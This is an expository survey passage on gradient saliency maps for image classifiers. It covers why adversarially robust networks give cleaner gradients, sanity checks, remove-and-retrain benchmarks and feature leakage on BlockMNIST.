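Retraining could make gradients cleaner in two ways. It may have stopped the network from using scattered features that it previously relied on, or it may have removed a sensitivity that ordinary images never triggered. The new map would look cleaner in both cases, but only in the first would the old noise have reflected how the network classified images.

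### Training against attacks

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues compared the loss gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. They clipped and rescaled the gradients for display but didn't smooth them. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other features that people notice. On Restricted ImageNet, one version of the training attacks could change each pixel by at most about 1.3 brightness levels, and another had a limit on the overall length of the change. Tsipras and colleagues judged the gradient maps by eye and called the experiments exploratory.

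They also used the gradients to change images much more than the training attacks had. With a robust network, the changed images often looked like members of another class, whereas with an ordinary network they looked like noisy copies of the originals.

They attribute this to the two kinds of network using different features, and illustrate it with a made-up dataset. The dataset has one strong feature, which matches the label 95 per cent of the time, and $d$ weak features. Each weak feature equals the label (1 or −1) times a small number $\eta$, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51 per cent of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.9 per cent of the time. An ordinary classifier therefore does best by spreading its weight over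 the weak features. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can reverse the sign of that average, so a robust classifier has to rely on the strong feature, which limits its accuracy to 95 per cent.

The ordinary classifier's gradient is spread thinly over 10,000 inputs, while the robust classifier's is concentrated in a single bright spot. Each gradient correctly shows what its classifier uses. The robust classifier's map is clean here because that classifier ignores features that contributed to the ordinary classifier's predictions. Tsipras and colleagues prove that the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness is unavoidable on their dataset, where any classifier with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy gets at most 19 per cent under attack.

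Robust networks are also less accurate in practice. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, compared ordinary and robust versions of two ImageNet networks. The robust GoogLeNet was 50.9 per cent accurate, against 68.9 per cent for the ordinary one, and the robust ResNet-50 was 56.3 per cent accurate, against 75.6 per cent. We would expect lower accuracy if the robust networks had lost useful features, but robust training is also a harder task, and the networks may just do it less well.

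Bansal and colleagues then took 1,735 photographs that all four networks classified correctly and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 25 brightness levels, which is easy to see. They computed the gradient of the class probability before and after adding the noise and compared the two maps. The average rank correlation was about 36 times higher for the robust networks. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the average for the ordinary networks must have been below 0.03, so their maps before and after the noise were almost unrelated. This test is harsher than Jiang and Chen's, which changed each value by at most one brightness step.

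### When the gradient resembles the picture

Adversarial training aims to steady a network's output, so why should its gradient start to look like the object? Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, begin with a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of $w \cdot x$. The smallest change that flips its decision has length

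$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

They use the same expression, with the gradient in place of $w$, to define the *alignment* between a picture and its gradient. For this classifier the gradient is $w$, so robustness and alignment are equal. If the picture is $(3, 4)$ and the weights are $(1, 0)$, an attacker needs a change of length 3. If the weights are $(3, 4)$, the attacker needs a change of length 5, the maximum for this picture. The classifier is hardest to fool when its gradient is proportional to the picture.

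This also helps to explain why penalising the *size* of a gradient can change its pattern. Suppose training needs a score of 5 for the picture $(3, 4)$. The weights $(1.67, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ both give that score, but the first has a length of 1.67 and the second a length of 1. The shortest gradient that keeps the network confident is therefore one that points along the picture. Since most photographs consist largely of broad patches, such a gradient should be less grainy.

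The formula needs a correction for networks with biases, because part of the score doesn't come from multiplying the gradient by the picture. It also works less well when the gradient of the predicted logit points in a different direction from the gradient of the difference between that logit and its closest rival. Etmann and colleagues prove upper bounds on a linear estimate of robustness that include these errors, but upper bounds can't guarantee a well-aligned gradient for any particular picture.

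To test the idea, they made networks robust with Ross and Doshi-Velez's gradient penalty instead of adversarial training. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet50 on ImageNet at seven penalty strengths. On both datasets, networks with higher median robustness had higher median alignment, although on MNIST the alignment eventually levelled off. The effect therefore doesn't depend on training with adversarial images.

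Within a single ImageNet network, however, robustness on a picture did not visibly correlate with how well the gradient aligned with that picture. The product of picture and gradient was positive about as often as negative, so a gradient was about as likely to resemble the picture's negative as the picture itself. Alignment ignores the sign, so its median rose as the products became more spread out. The linear theory therefore explains differences between ImageNet networks better than differences between pictures. Etmann and colleagues think the penalty also made the ImageNet networks more nearly linear, which fits their finding that the alignment term's share of one bound rose from below 0.55 to almost 0.85.

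They also warn against treating alignment as a measure of interpretability. Shifting or rescaling the pixel values changes it, and on MNIST it can miss what a map shows in the black background, because those pixels are zero. A gradient that resembles the picture is more plausible, but the resemblance doesn't make it a more faithful measure of sensitivity, because the noisy gradient was already exact for its own network.

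### Logits as a model of the data

Srinivas and Fleuret offer a different explanation, in which a logit's gradient describes pictures of the class and not just the boundary between classes. They treat the logits as unnormalised log-densities, meaning scores for how likely each combination of picture and class is:

$$p(x, c) = \frac{\exp S_c(x)}{Z}$$

The constant $Z$ makes all the probabilities add up to one. Dividing by the total for all classes at a given picture cancels $Z$ and gives the usual softmax, so this reading agrees with everything the classifier predicts. If the classes are equally common, it also follows that

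$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid c) = \nabla_x S_c(x)$$

The left-hand side is the direction that makes the picture more typical of the class, according to the network's implicit model of the data. On this reading, the gradient of the gazelle logit is the direction that makes the picture more typical of gazelles under that model. Gradients would come out clean when the implicit model is close to the real distribution of pictures.

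The reading is optional. Adding the same function to every logit changes the implicit model but leaves the predictions alone, so ordinary training doesn't single out one model of the data. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore added a training term that does, called score matching. It tries to match the logit's gradient to the gradient of the true log-density. Nobody knows the true density, but integration by parts gives an equivalent objective that needs only the network and real pictures:

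$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{trace}\big(\nabla_x^2 S_c(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \nabla_x S_c(x)\rVert^2\Big]$$

Minimising the first term makes the logit curve downwards around real pictures, and minimising the second flattens its slope there. Together they bring real pictures closer to local maxima of the logit. Calculating the exact curvature takes a lot of computation, so Srinivas and Fleuret estimated it from the change in the logit after adding a little random noise. They also trained a network with the opposite aim, rewarding upward curvature up to a limit, and another with only a penalty on the gradient's size.

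All four networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used the same slightly rounded activation function, so differences in activation sharpness can't explain the results. To see what each implicit model had learned, Srinivas and Fleuret started with random inputs, followed the gradient to increase a class's logit, and used a separately trained classifier to classify the resulting inputs.

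| Training | Accuracy on test pictures | Generated pictures that the other classifier recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient penalty only | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Reversed curvature term | 74.87% | 16.40% |

None of the generated pictures was realistic, but those from the networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty were smoother. Those networks' gradient maps also looked much more like the objects, while reversing the curvature term gave the noisiest maps. In the ordinary network, adding noise to real pictures raised the logit on average, so under its implicit model, noisy pictures were more typical of a class than clean ones.

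The reversed version is a useful control because it shows that extra training terms don't automatically clean up gradients. But the gradient penalty, which is not explicitly meant to model the data, did better at generating recognisable pictures than score matching, which also includes a gradient penalty. The experiment therefore shows that shaping the logit around real pictures affects the noise, but not that a better model of the data is the cause. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why the penalty alone works so well.

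The penalty also lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, which suggests that much of the noise was unnecessary for the task. Similarly, Mehrpanah and colleagues' smoother networks reached the same accuracy with less noisy gradients. The original network might still have used some of the noise, even if it didn't need to.

### A good picture of the wrong thing

If the density reading is right, a clean logit gradient can mislead in a way that a noisy one doesn't. Suppose $a$ describes an animal's horns and $b$ the colour of its coat. Gazelles cluster around $(1, 3)$ and impalas around $(-1, 3)$, with equal spread in every direction, and each logit is the exact log-density of its class:

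$$S_{\text{gazelle}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a - 1)^2 + (b - 3)^2\big], \qquad S_{\text{impala}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a + 1)^2 + (b - 3)^2\big]$$

For an animal at $(0, 1)$, the gradient of the gazelle logit is $(1, 2)$, so a map would show the coat as twice as influential as the horns. This correctly describes what would make the animal a more typical gazelle. But the gradient of the impala logit is $(-1, 2)$, and the difference between the two gradients is $(2, 0)$, so the coat has no effect on the choice between the classes. A map of the gazelle logit could therefore show a clear, complete gazelle and explain little about why the network didn't predict "impala".

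Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers for this reason. For anyone who must use them, they recommend networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty, whose gradients better estimate the slope of the data distribution. This makes sense for learning what a class looks like, but it doesn't solve the problem with the coat.

The density reading can't explain all clean gradients, though. Tsipras and colleagues differentiated the loss, and Bansal and colleagues differentiated the class probability. Anything that all the logits share cancels out of both, yet robust networks still gave clean maps. At least part of the improvement must therefore be in how these networks compare classes.

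### Less sensitivity off the manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose that gradients look sensible when a network is less sensitive to unrealistic changes than to realistic ones. They call this off-manifold robustness. To measure it, they add random noise $u$ to a picture, keep only the part $u_{\text{off}}$ that points off the data manifold, and compare the effects on the output $f$:

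$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u) - f(x))^2\big]}$$

They prove that, for very small noise, this ratio equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. For the score $a + 50b$, where $b$ is zero in all real data, the share is $2500/2501$, or more than 99.9 per cent. If retraining reduced the weight on $b$ from 50 to 0.1, the share would fall to about 1 per cent.

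The theorem is close to a restatement, because for tiny changes the gradient *is* the network's response. It doesn't explain why robust training should reduce sensitivity to unrealistic changes more than to realistic ones, when attacks and penalties apply to both alike. Srinivas and colleagues attribute the difference to the classification loss, which is computed on real pictures. In the example, reducing the weight on $a$ makes the classifier less confident about real inputs, which raises the loss. Reducing the weight on $b$ changes nothing on real inputs, so a penalty can remove that weight without raising the loss.

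This is the second way retraining could clean up a gradient, and it supports critics of the raw gradient, because the removed noise would have been a real sensitivity that played no part in ordinary predictions. If $b$ did vary with the class, as non-robust features do, removing that sensitivity would also raise the loss.

Srinivas and colleagues also separate the *signal* in a picture from the *distractor*. When a network has to tell cats from dogs on random backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. An image can stay realistic when its background changes, so a gradient can lie on the data manifold without highlighting the animal. They prove that the best possible classifier, one that knows the true distribution of each class, has a gradient confined to the signal. They hypothesise that people find gradients sensible exactly when the gradients are confined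 in this way.

The distinction doesn't always apply. Srinivas and colleagues note that handwritten digits have no distractor in their sense, and neither do large datasets of varied classes in which the background helps identify the class. ImageNet, the source of many of the best-known clean maps, seems to fit that second description. An optimal classifier's gradient on such a dataset could cover the grass around a gazelle as well as the animal itself.

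In their experiments, networks trained with a gradient penalty, random noise or adversarial attacks were all more robust off the manifold than on it. Off-manifold robustness also correlated well with how closely the networks' gradients resembled those of a generative model, which is trained to produce realistic pictures. This similarity score measures how sensible the gradients look without relying on judgement by eye. But it compares them with another model of the *data*, so a high score is evidence that the gradients are plausible, not that they are faithful to the classifier. They also found that weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness affect accuracy and the look of the gradients differently, so more robustness isn't always better.

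Robust training doesn't remove all off-manifold sensitivity. On Bordt and colleagues' generated digits, about 54 per cent of the gradient's squared length still came from its off-manifold component after adversarial training.

### Do clean gradients make a network robust?

The link between robustness and clean gradients also appears with randomised smoothing, as it does in networks trained on attacks or with a penalty. Randomised smoothing classifies a picture by combining a network's answers for many noisy copies of it. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found that following the gradient of a smoothed classifier also produces pictures that resemble the target class.

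If a classifier uses randomised smoothing and averages its class scores over noisy copies of the input, applying SmoothGrad to the underlying network gives the classifier's own raw gradient. This also complicates the idea that SmoothGrad explains the wrong function.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction by training networks to have clean gradients. Alongside the usual loss, they rewarded each class's gradient for pointing in the same direction as a target:

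$$g(x, c) = r_c - x$$

Here $r_c$ is a picture that represents class $c$, such as the average of its training pictures or the nearest example to $x$. In a more principled version, the targets came from a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise. The classifiers were never trained on perturbed pictures, and the extra term constrained the direction of the gradients but not their size.

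Ganz and colleagues report that these networks were much more robust than ordinary ones, and comparable to adversarially trained networks. Adding the term to two existing kinds of adversarial training also improved accuracy under attack, by up to 2.24 and 5.25 per cent. Training therefore did more than add the same attractive pattern to every logit, which would have left the predictions as easy to attack as before. The targets help to explain why, because the difference between the targets for two classes is $r_i - r_j$, which points from one class's representative picture to the other's.

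Noack, Ahern and colleagues, in *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, included controls that help to separate the pattern of a gradient from its size. They trained networks to match a target map for each picture while also keeping the gradient of the correct class's logit small. The table gives some of their results for CIFAR-10, where the attack could change each value by up to 4/255:

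| Training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00% | 0.74% |
| Target: scrambled SmoothGrad map from a robust network | 85.70% | 29.19% |
| Target: SmoothGrad map from an ordinary network | 84.39% | 28.00% |
| Target: raw gradient from a robust network | 85.39% | 39.93% |
| Target: SmoothGrad map from a robust network | 85.69% | 46.64% |
| Adversarial training | 90.34% | 59.43% |

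Training with scrambled maps, which contain no information about the object, still raised accuracy under attack from under 1 per cent to 29 per cent. Noack and colleagues attribute this gain to the smaller gradients. Training with the same maps unscrambled added another 17 percentage points at the same accuracy on unattacked images, so the pattern matters as well.

Noack and colleagues conclude that interpretable gradients are a crucial factor in robustness. But SmoothGrad maps from an ordinary network helped no more than scrambled maps did, which counts against that conclusion because SmoothGrad is supposed to make gradients more interpretable. Information from a network that was already robust helped most, and the new network may have been copying what the robust one had learned. They reply that smoothing the robust network's maps improved the results further. On MNIST, the new network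 also beat both adversarially trained networks under the strongest attack, but it scored only 11.5 per cent, against their 10.9 and 5.5 per cent.

### Sixty-five graduate students

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra layer that blurs the network's feature maps. Because the blurring is part of the network, the gradient is still the exact derivative of the function that makes the prediction. The networks were a small LeNet for Fashion-MNIST and ResNets for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. The saliency maps show the gradient of the predicted class's logit.

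Adversarial training concentrated the gradient on fewer pixels, most clearly on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and made the maps steadier when the researchers added noise to the pictures. Blurring made them steadier still. But relative to the change in the logits, adversarial training made the maps *less* stable on all three datasets. Blurring improved these scores somewhat, but the ordinary networks still had the best ones. This measure may put robust networks at a disadvantage, since their logits change less and the same change in a map is therefore larger in relative terms.

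The researchers then showed 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision maps for 20 pictures from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The students rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision, and on whether it made them trust the classification. They didn't know which network each map came from.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
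|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the classification (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Faithfulness score, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness score, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

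The ratings measure plausibility, because the students saw pictures and maps and couldn't check what the networks had used. The faithfulness score tests this by removing the pixels that a map ranks highest and measuring how quickly accuracy falls. Higher scores are better. The score hardly changed on these two datasets, while the ratings rose by about a point. On Imagenette, which wasn't in the survey, adversarial training left the score at 0.13 and blurring raised it to 0.19.

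The students also gave their lowest trust ratings to maps from the networks that were most accurate on ordinary pictures. Those networks are much easier to attack, so there is some reason to distrust them, but nothing suggests the students could tell this from the maps.

### Whose gradient is it?

Any retrained network, like Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalised networks, is a different function from the original, so its clean gradient can't explain the original's decision, even if both gave the same answer. In Bansal and colleagues' comparison, the ordinary ResNet-50 was 19 percentage points more accurate than the robust one, so for at least 19 per cent of the test photographs, the robust network's map would explain a mistake that the ordinary network didn't make.

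One result from Srinivas and Fleuret seems to count against this. They used maps from all four of their networks to choose the least relevant pixels in each picture, replaced those pixels with the picture's average value, and tested the *ordinary* network on the altered pictures. It stayed more accurate when the maps came from the score-matched or penalised network than when they came from its own gradient. Someone could conclude that another network's gradient explains the ordinary network better than its own does.

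However, the test measures importance, so a map that outlines the object will do well whenever the network depends on the object but not the background. Even an outline drawn by a person might do well. The ordinary network's own gradient is still the only one of the four that correctly predicts how that network's logit responds to tiny changes in the input.

Cleaning up the original network's map can also make it look like another network's. Bansal and colleagues found that as they averaged more noisy copies in SmoothGrad, the ordinary ResNet-50's maps became up to 1.4 times as similar to the raw gradients of the version retrained to be robust. Guided backpropagation raised the average similarity from 0.239 to 0.377. The smoothed maps may have brought out features that both networks use, but they also hid differences between two networks that behave very differently under attack. Getting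 a map that is both clean and exact for the network making the decisions requires deploying the retrained network and accepting its errors.

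## Whether large gradients mark the features a network uses

A network's score can be very sensitive to small changes in a part of the image that contributed nothing to its prediction. So even in a gradient map with no noise, the brightest pixels may not be the ones that mattered most to the prediction, although people usually assume they are.

Raw gradients pass one well-known set of tests that many sharper-looking methods fail, but they do badly on tests of whether the pixels they rank highly are important.

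### Scrambling the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two checks for any method that claims to explain a trained network. One replaces the network's weights with random values, starting at the output and working down to the input, and compares the saliency map at each stage with the original. A map that stays the same throughout can't explain anything the network learned. The other check retrains the network on randomly permuted labels until it predicts those labels for more than 95 per cent of its training pictures. The network can do this only by memorising, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

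Raw gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both checks. Grad-CAM differentiates the class logit with respect to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Guided backpropagation maps did not change when the weights were randomized, on any architecture or dataset. They did change when the labels were permuted, but they still highlighted most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produces very similar pictures.

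Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input had mixed results. On Inception v3, the outline of a bird was still visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights. The rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high, but that of the signed values fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply gradients by the input image, so the bird in the map came largely from the photograph.

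These results count in favour of the raw gradient, but passing both checks shows only that a map depends on the weights. A method that used the weights to seed a random number generator would also pass, even though its maps would be random noise.

Raw gradients also pass the weight-randomization test easily. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient is $W^\top D\,w_c$, where $w_c$ holds the output weights for the class. Random output weights turn this into a random combination of the rows of $W$, and there is no reason to expect that to resemble the old gradient. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that left the backward pass unmodified was sensitive to random weights. It suggests that random weights may also make the network less smooth, which would add noise to the gradient. The review *Gradient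 based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) mentions the option of shuffling a layer's trained weights, which would at least keep their sizes the same.

Gradient maps often change greatly even without randomisation. The gradients of Woerl and colleagues' equally accurate ResNet18s had a cosine similarity of only about 0.26, so a low similarity after randomisation doesn't show that the original map contained anything useful. A small change can also make a failing method more sensitive to randomisation. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient-times-input so that the outline of a handwritten 3 disappeared from the map of a network fitted to randomised data.

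### Removing pixels and training again

Deleting a map's top-ranked pixels tests importance more directly, but a picture full of blanks is unlike anything the network saw in training, and that alone can ruin its accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they blanked out a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs with the same kind of blanks reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the information was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

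Their test, called remove-and-retrain (ROAR), therefore trains a new network from scratch each time. Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels of every training and test picture with the explanation method, replaced a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour value, trained the network on the altered pictures, and measured its accuracy. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly. They repeated the training five times for each setting and compared every method with a random ranking and an edge detector.

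They checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four carried information about the label. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless inputs at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell fairly early, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until they had removed all 12 useless inputs.

On ImageNet and two datasets of food and bird photographs, raw gradients were no better than a random ranking. Neither were Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad was worse than a single gradient, although it takes many times as much computation. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. The three are related by

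$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i^2 = \bar{g}^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(g)$$

where $g_i$ is one pixel's derivative at the $i$-th noisy copy and $\bar{g}$ is its average, which is what SmoothGrad gives.

One input follows the rippled line, and another has a constant slope of 2. Over many ripples, the rippled input's slope has a mean of 1 and a variance of 50. SmoothGrad ranks the steady input higher, by 2 to 1. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both rank the rippled input higher, by 51 to 4 and 50 to 0 respectively.

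VarGrad's success suggests that the fluctuations carry information, since the variance of a pixel's derivative identified informative pixels better than its average, which is the part SmoothGrad keeps. There may be a simpler explanation, such as derivatives fluctuating most around edges and textures, which tend to lie on objects. Signs may also matter. Hooker and colleagues give formulas for the raw gradient and SmoothGrad that keep the sign, so if they ranked pixels by signed value, they would have counted strongly negative derivatives as unimportant. Squares and variances avoid this problem because they are never negative.

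*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR scores are persistently biased toward blurry maps. As with the score used to tune FORGrad, a grainy map could do badly even if it marked the right region, because deleting scattered pixels leaves their neighbours in place. But this bias can't fully explain the results, since SmoothGrad maps usually look smoother than raw gradients and still scored worse.

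### Keeping the top or the bottom

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, focused on the raw gradient of the predicted class's logit. They ranked pixels by the size of their gradients, ignoring sign, to test the assumption that pixels with larger gradients are more relevant to the prediction.

They kept a share $k$ of the pixels and blanked out the rest. In one set of pictures they kept the pixels with the largest gradients and in another those with the smallest. They trained new networks on each set and subtracted the accuracies:

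$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k)$$

If networks trained on the top 10 per cent of pixels reach 60 per cent accuracy and those trained on the bottom 10 per cent reach 70 per cent, the score is −10 points. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means that the pixels with the smallest gradients are more useful for the task than those with the largest.

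| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | two hidden layers | positive | positive, and considerably higher |
| Fashion-MNIST | two hidden layers | about the same as random for most $k$ | positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | negative for $k$ below 40% | positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad classes) | ResNet18 | negative for $k$ below 40% | positive |

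The negative scores are more damaging than ROAR's finding of "no better than random", but they weren't equally clear on every architecture. When Shah and colleagues kept 20 per cent of the pixels, an ordinary DenseNet121 scored about −5 points, while InceptionV3 scored about 2 and VGG11 about 1. Adversarially trained versions of all three scored about 15.

Differentiating the loss instead of the logit gave the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10. The added-function problem affects the gradients of single logits but not the gradient of the loss, so it can't be the main reason for the failure.

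Shah and colleagues also asked whether the poor rankings were left over from the random starting weights. Across all pixels in all the images, gradients after training were uncorrelated with gradients before training and at least ten times as large, so the trained map is probably not just the initial map with something added. The architecture could still have a fixed effect, such as the grain that max-pooling causes, because two maps can be equally grainy with bright pixels in different places.

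### What a new network can learn

Both of these tests measure what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, whereas an explanation is supposed to describe the old network. For example, the gradient of the network that uses only the first of four identical inputs correctly marks that input as the important one. If someone deletes that input and retrains, the new network uses one of the others and loses no accuracy. DiffROAR would also be zero, since any one of the inputs is enough to get every answer right.

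Photographs are so redundant that a random tenth of the pixels was enough for 63.53 per cent accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend deleting different shares of the pixels, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of some information is gone. Shah and colleagues say their main limitation is assuming that a retrained network learns the same features as the original, though they cite evidence that networks with the same architecture learn similar ones. But similar features needn't come from the same pixels, and Woerl and colleagues' networks had very different gradients from one another.

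Redundancy can explain a score near zero but not a negative one. Another possible cause is the pattern of the blanks, which depends on the old network's gradient for the class it predicted. A new network could learn to infer the class from the shape of the blanks, which might reveal more when the bottom-ranked pixels are left. On CIFAR-10, Shah and colleagues got the same results when they filled the blanks with random noise instead of zeros, but a network can presumably still distinguish the noise from the image.

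Shah and colleagues also ran DiffROAR without retraining, which tests the original network directly. The ordinary ResNets still failed and the adversarially trained ones still passed, so retraining isn't the only cause of the ResNets' poor results. Among the simpler networks with two hidden layers, ordinary and robust versions both passed. Shah and colleagues put little weight on these results because the networks weren't trained on pictures with blanks, so the blanks themselves may affect the outputs. Retraining addresses this problem, but it tests a different network from the one whose gradients are in question.

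### A block with no digit

To avoid this choice, Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the relevant pixels were. Each picture consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains a square patch with lines and diagonals, whatever the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

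Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both got 99.99 per cent of test pictures right. When Shah and colleagues set every pixel in the null block to zero, the predictions stayed the same for almost every picture. The null block was designed to be irrelevant to the label, and this test shows that the networks' predictions hardly depend on it.

The gradient maps of ordinary networks nevertheless highlighted both blocks. This happened with a ResNet18 and a simpler fully connected network, and also with other pairs of digits and all ten digits. The gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted the digit but not the null block.

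Shah and colleagues suspected that the null block had large gradients because a digit appears there in other pictures. They call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one picture highlights places where discriminative features occur elsewhere in the dataset. To test this, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit was always at the top. Ordinary networks trained on it had large gradients on the digit and small ones on the null block.

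The comparison is clean because the null block contained the same pattern in both versions and only the digit's possible positions changed. It also shows that the extra brightness is unrelated to grain or instability, so even a perfectly smooth gradient could leak in the same way.

The networks trained with the digit at the top were only about 55 per cent accurate when it moved to the bottom, even though a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the digit always being close to an edge of the picture, which a network can use to work out absolute positions.

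### Why the gradient leaks

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the task. An input consists of $d$ blocks of numbers:

$$x = [\,\eta g_1,\ \dots,\ y u^* + \eta g_j,\ \dots,\ \eta g_d\,]$$

The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and $u^*$ is a fixed pattern of length 1. The signal $y u^*$ appears in one block $j$, chosen at random from the first half. Every block also contains a little random noise $\eta g_i$, where $g_i$ has length at most 1. The blocks in the second half contain only noise.

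The network has one hidden layer of infinitely many ReLU units. Chizat and Bach showed earlier that if gradient descent converges in this setting, it reaches a max-margin classifier, which makes its least confident correct answer as confident as possible for a given size of weights. Shah and colleagues prove that when $\eta$ is below $1/(10d)$, there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient has the same non-zero length on every block in the first half and is exactly zero on every block in the second half. The gradient therefore separates blocks that sometimes matter from blocks that never do, but does not show which block matters in a given input. The theorem is stated for the loss gradient, but with a single output, the logit gradient is parallel to it.

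The smallest case makes the reason visible. Let the input be ten numbers without noise, where one of the first five is 1 or −1 and all the others are 0. Apart from its overall scale, the classifier in the proof is

$$S(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(s + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s), \qquad s = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

It scores 2 when the signal is 1 and −2 when it is −1, wherever the signal is. Both units depend on the input only through the sum $s$, so the gradient always consists of five equal numbers followed by five zeros. (At $s = 1$ and $s = -1$ one unit sits on its kink. This makes the size of the five numbers a matter of convention, but they are still equal.)

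Training would favour units that sum over all five positions, rather than units that each specialise in one, because summing gives larger margins for the same size of weights. Suppose the input weights of each unit have a total length of 1. A unit that covers all five positions can give each of them a weight of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45. A specialised unit can give its own position a weight of 1, but only a fifth of such units respond to any one input, so the average effect is 0.2.

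The theorem proves only that one such max-margin classifier behaves this way, not that all of them do, and it applies to infinitely wide networks after training has converged. Shah and colleagues therefore trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on the ten-number task. These networks had equal gradients on all five relevant inputs, as the theorem predicts.

Adversarially trained networks of the same kind had large gradients only at the input position that held the signal. Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training tends to produce specialised units with a threshold, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_i - 1)$, which stays off until $x_i$ exceeds a third. Only the unit for the position that holds the signal would then be on, so only that position would have a gradient. They prove that a classifier made of such units would have this property, but not that adversarial training produces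 such a classifier.

### Sensitivity once more

A defender of the raw gradient can accept all of this and still maintain that the gradient is correct. In the ten-number task, let $x_2 = 1$ and everything else be 0. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 increases the score as much as raising $x_2$ by 0.1, and the equal gradients correctly predict this. The gradient doesn't show that setting $x_2$ to zero would reduce the score to zero, while setting $x_1$ to zero would change nothing because it is already zero.

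A linear classifier that adds up the first five inputs has the same five equal weights, and those weights are correct. As with the two investments, one has to multiply each weight by its input to see which input produced a particular answer. The theorem is therefore a good argument against using the size of a slope to measure importance, but not against using the slope to measure sensitivity.

Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't fix the map on BlockMNIST, because the pattern in the null block has nonzero pixels. Shah and colleagues found leakage there with Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the score back through the network using its own set of rules). They also found it with occlusion, which uses no gradients and instead measures how much the score changes when a small patch of the picture is covered.

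The occlusion result complicates the claim that the null block is irrelevant. Erasing the whole block didn't change the predicted labels, but covering parts of it evidently changed the score. Perhaps a half-erased square looks more like a digit than a complete square or a blank does. Shah and colleagues don't report how much erasing the whole block changed the logits or log-odds, so a moderate effect on the score could have gone unnoticed.

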